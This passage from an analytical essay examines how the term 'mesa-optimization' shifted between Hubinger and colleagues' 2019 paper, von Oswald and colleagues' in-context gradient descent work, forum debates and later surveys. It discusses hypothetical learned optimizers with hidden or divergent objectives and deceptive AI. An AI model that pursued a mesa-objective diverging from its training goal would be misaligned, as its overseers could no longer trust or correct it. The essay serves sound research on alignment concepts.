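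The number-pair networks are hard to classify. Von Oswald and colleagues described the regression training as meta-learning, or learning to learn. In the 2024 revision of their second paper, they class these experiments as explicit meta-learning, in which the training task forces a network to learn from examples. By that description, the networks with the clearest evidence of gradient descent fall close to the category that the 2019 paper set aside.

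One can also argue that the number-pair networks' task is learning but not quite optimization. Training scores only the network's answer for the new input, not how well a slope fits the pairs. Any method that gave good answers would score well, and fitting a line is one such method. By contrast, when developers train a system to tune gradient descent, they score it directly on how far it lowers a loss.

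Hubinger and colleagues don't strictly separate meta-optimization from mesa-optimization either. They cite work by Andrychowicz and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network to do the job of gradient descent, both as an example of meta-optimization and as evidence that training could produce an agent with its own internal optimization steps. They also expected that mesa-optimization in the systems of 2019 would probably require "an artificial setup specifically designed to induce" it. A stream of regression problems is also an artificial setup, but that alone doesn't disqualify the networks trained on it.

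Training a network only to predict the next item also pushes it to learn from its input, because each sequence in the main experiments followed a new random rule. These networks look like a better example of optimization that nobody asked for because they had to work out how to pair the items without being told which numbers were inputs and which were answers. A language model trained on ordinary text would be a much clearer case, but the evidence for in-context gradient descent is weakest there.

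### The 2020 dispute over Botvinick's networks

In 2020 a post on an AI safety forum described the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick's account of experiments at DeepMind, where researchers had used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks, which carry activations over from one time step to the next. In a typical task, the network chose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks adapted to new machines by changing their activations, not their weights, and the researchers concluded that a second learning algorithm had emerged. Some readers took this as evidence for mesa-optimization.

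Rohin Shah thought the result was almost no evidence that the networks had learned to search. The best way to play the machines is to track past payouts and choose accordingly. Reinforcement learning often finds a nearly optimal way to act, so anyone who knew the field should have expected networks that did this. Shah was happy to say the networks had learned a learning algorithm. But the evidence concerned only behavior, and a network can behave well because it has memorized a good strategy. Hubinger agreed that the result was not evidence about the networks' internal structure, and so not really evidence about mesa-optimization.

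The post cited a related OpenAI experiment in which an agent learned to find its way out of mazes. The post's author found it hard to imagine how the agent could do this quickly and reliably without something that deserved to be called search, and also joked about seeing search everywhere. Shah replied that such a broad sense of "search" makes the question trivial. Any generally intelligent system can learn quickly, so in that sense it would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make this more or less likely.

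Shah originally read "search" in the 2019 paper as an illustration of learning in general. Other people Shah talked to disagreed about what "search" meant and how much mesa-optimization had to do with it. So the loose sense of "mesa-optimization" predates the research on attention layers.

Another participant distinguished networks that only identify which familiar task they have been given from networks that learn something new. Gibson and colleagues' networks that recognized stored Markov chains belong to the first kind. The number-pair networks are closer to the second, because they fit functions that did not occur in training.

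The work on attention layers also avoids Shah's main objection, at least for a single linear layer, because von Oswald and colleagues compared weights as well as behavior. It leaves open whether a learning algorithm is enough to count as mesa-optimization, or whether the term also requires a search in some narrower sense.

### Changes of wording in the von Oswald papers

The December 2022 version of the first paper doesn't use "mesa" or cite the 2019 paper. In its abstract, von Oswald and colleagues write that trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass". Readers in the forum discussion that month were already calling the networks mesa-optimizers. The paper's first author joined the discussion and mentioned working on a second version. In the abstract of the 2023 version, von Oswald and colleagues write that the networks "become mesa-optimizers", which they explain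 as learning models by gradient descent in the forward pass. The forum discussion may have prompted this change, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The central result for one layer was the same in both versions.

There is neither a search nor an objective in that explanation, although gradient descent implies some loss to descend. In the second paper, from September 2023, von Oswald and colleagues define mesa-optimization as a learned process in the forward pass that first constructs an internal objective and then solves it by optimization. This definition is close to the looser wording in the 2019 paper's glossary. However, they also write that the early layers "implicitly define internal objective functions".

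The 2023 version of the second paper gives two further explanations of the prefix. In one passage, "mesa" means that the optimization happens in the forward pass and leaves the layer's parameters unchanged. In another, mesa-optimization is the discovery of an optimization algorithm through learning. The hand-built layer fits only the first explanation, because it takes its step in the forward pass but was not discovered through training. Von Oswald and colleagues still call this step "mesa-gradient descent", and they call a design with a built-in solver a "mesa-layer".

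The 2024 revision uses the word to stress that the mechanism comes from training, but it still refers to a mesa-objective, so treating the remark as a complete definition would be unfair. Von Oswald and colleagues also kept the two-step definition in a workshop abstract that year, so the wording didn't change steadily in one direction.

In the 2023 version of their paper, von Oswald and colleagues declined to comment on the possible risks of mesa-optimization and offered their networks to safety researchers as a "simple mesa-optimization toy model". They also wrote that their experiments with language models were, strictly speaking, not enough to show that standard transformers contain mesa-optimization.

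### Surveys and recent papers

The stricter sense remained in use. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey from the same month as the second paper, defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned model that searches according to "an explicitly specified objective function". Both papers cite Hubinger and colleagues for the term but define it differently.

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one of two competing explanations of in-context learning. The other is that models match patterns they learned in training. Under the first explanation, training leads the transformer to represent an optimization algorithm "as well as a (learned) objective function", which lets it produce its own learning signal from the examples. Anwar and colleagues see overwhelming evidence that transformers can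 solve simple supervised tasks this way, but consider it unclear whether training on language has the same result.

The evidence that Anwar and colleagues cite supports only half of their definition. Akyürek, Garg, Ahn and their colleagues showed that transformers can carry out or closely imitate learning algorithms, but they did not find an objective separate from the update rule. The objective is "learned" in the weak sense that training selected an update rule that fits squared error. Anwar and colleagues also ask for more rigorous ways to tell mesa-optimization from other in-context learning. These would have to test for the objective as well as the algorithm, and existing experiments mostly test for the algorithm.

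Three more recent papers can't establish a trend, but they show that the term still has no single meaning. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues applied it to their Sokoban planner, while *MesaNet* used the prefix for a built-in solver. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes mesa-optimizers as internal optimizers whose objectives "diverge from specified training goals". Hubinger and colleagues don't require this divergence, since their mesa-optimizers can be robustly aligned, meaning that their objectives agree with the base objective even in new situations. *Institutional AI* soon softens its claim to objectives that "can differ", then presents research on in-context learning as a continuation of the same hypothesis.

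The table compares the definitions. Its last column shows whether training has to produce the optimizer.

| Use of the term | Objective | Process | Must come from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Explicitly represented | Search | Yes |
| von Oswald and colleagues, first paper, 2023 version | Not mentioned | Gradient descent | Yes |
| von Oswald and colleagues, second paper, 2023 version | Internal, implicitly defined | Optimization | Yes, but "mesa" also names hand-built steps |
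| *Large Language Model Alignment*, 2023 | Explicitly specified | Search | Yes |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Learned | Optimization | Yes |
| *Institutional AI*, 2026 | Different from the training goal | Search | Yes |

### What the word is for

The December 2022 forum exchange was mostly about why it matters whether mesa-optimizers exist. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, saw strong evidence that they do. Another commenter replied that the worry concerns real-world consequences. This commenter accepted that the networks contain an optimization process, but pointed out that most functions are safe to optimize.

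Dalrymple agreed that the networks only improve the fit of an internal model to the data in their input and don't pursue consequences. But he thought the result still removed one argument against expecting deceptive AI, that a learned optimizer would be too inefficient, or too unlikely to emerge from training, to occur in practice. A skeptic could still argue that training favors optimizers whose only objective is to predict well over those whose objective is to change the world. Dalrymple expected someone to find the second kind in Decision Transformers, which choose actions, but knew of no such finding at the time.

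His argument works for gradient descent on a linear model, but the regression experiments don't show that a network can learn to plan as easily.

The 2019 paper gives each side some support. Its definition doesn't mention consequences, but its section on safety describes optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world" as a particular concern. The two commenters agreed about what the networks do but disagreed about how much of the original worry the term "mesa-optimization" should imply.

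*Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests making that worry part of the definition. Researchers would ask whether a model can make long-term plans that would lead to catastrophe if carried out, rather than whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization. The post places systems on a spectrum. Language models that reason step by step in text are at the lower end, followed by models with a memory or scratchpad for their plans. At the upper end is an AI that simulates large parts of the world and searches the simulations for the outcome it rates highest. The number-pair networks would be of no concern because they make no plans.

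This proposal is useful for deciding which optimizers to study because it focuses on the systems that matter most, but it would be a poor replacement for the 2019 definition. If only dangerous planners count, the definition already settles whether mesa-optimizers are dangerous. Two models could run the same search, and only the one with access to harmful plans would qualify. The proposal also covers reasoning that extends over many forward passes, with text in between, while von Oswald and colleagues mean a process within a single forward pass.

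In the comments, a reader cited the papers on in-context gradient descent as evidence that models literally run this algorithm. A co-author of the post considered the papers an initial hypothesis rather than a finding. The reader answered that the 12-layer transformers of Garg and colleagues could learn small neural networks from examples in the prompt about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent. That is impressive, but it is behavioral evidence, so Shah's 2020 objection applies. Another commenter was more interested in what a model computes, how, and to what end than in how much mesa-optimization was happening, and the co-author agreed that this was the better question.

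### Whether the term was stretched

The best argument that the meaning of "mesa-optimization" has not changed is that the 2019 paper's examples include learning algorithms. If training leads a stack of attention layers to implement gradient descent, the stack seems to be just what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

A more modest defense is that the meaning changed but the change did no harm. The 2019 paper did not define an optimizer precisely, and researchers normally adapt vague terms when they apply them to real networks. Von Oswald and colleagues also stated their own definition in the abstract of the second paper, where readers could easily find it. But they did not present that definition as new, which weakens this defense. They wrote that Hubinger and colleagues had named this phenomenon and that they themselves had adopted the notion.

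Critics argue that the newer usage drops a defining condition, which is that the system explicitly represents its objective. Nostalgebraist, for example, objects that the layers have no separate objective that someone could replace. The papers' own wording supports the critics, because an objective that the layers "implicitly define" is not, on an ordinary reading, one that they explicitly represent. The breadth of the 2019 paper's examples is a good reason to forgive the newer usage, but that usage still omits the condition.

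So the term was stretched, mainly by accepting an implicit objective in place of an explicit one, and further by applying "mesa" to hand-built steps and layers. The usage is easiest to defend for deep networks that learned to predict sequences, and hardest for a single layer trained on regression problems, because its single step could be descending more than one loss.

Readers can misinterpret the experiments if they apply evidence about one sense of "mesa-optimizer" to the other. The experiments don't show that networks have hidden goals, though someone who knows the term from AI safety may conclude this on hearing that mesa-optimizers exist. They also don't show that mesa-optimizers are harmless, though someone who knows the term from the attention papers may conclude this because the mesa-optimizers in those papers only fit lines.

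The term "mesa-objective" causes similar confusion. Suppose the true rule is doubling, but noise adds 1 to both targets, giving the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 5). The in-context loss is lowest at a slope of 2.6, where it is 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the true slope of 2. For an input of 3, a slope of 2.6 predicts 7.8, but the noise-free answer is 6. A network that minimized the in-context loss would therefore do worse on the task it was trained for. In the 2019 vocabulary, this looks like a conflict between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Statisticians call it overfitting, and the usual remedy is a penalty on large weights.

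Plainer terms would avoid most of these problems. The December 2022 abstract already used one: "implements gradient descent in its forward pass" describes the finding without suggesting a goal. "In-context gradient descent" is a shorter way to describe the same finding. For Botvinick's networks, "learned learning algorithm" fits what the researchers observed, and "meta-learned" indicates that the training task required learning from examples. "Learned planner" would suit the Sokoban networks. Authors could then keep "mesa-optimizer" for trained models that meet the 2019 definition, and say so explicitly when they mean something broader.
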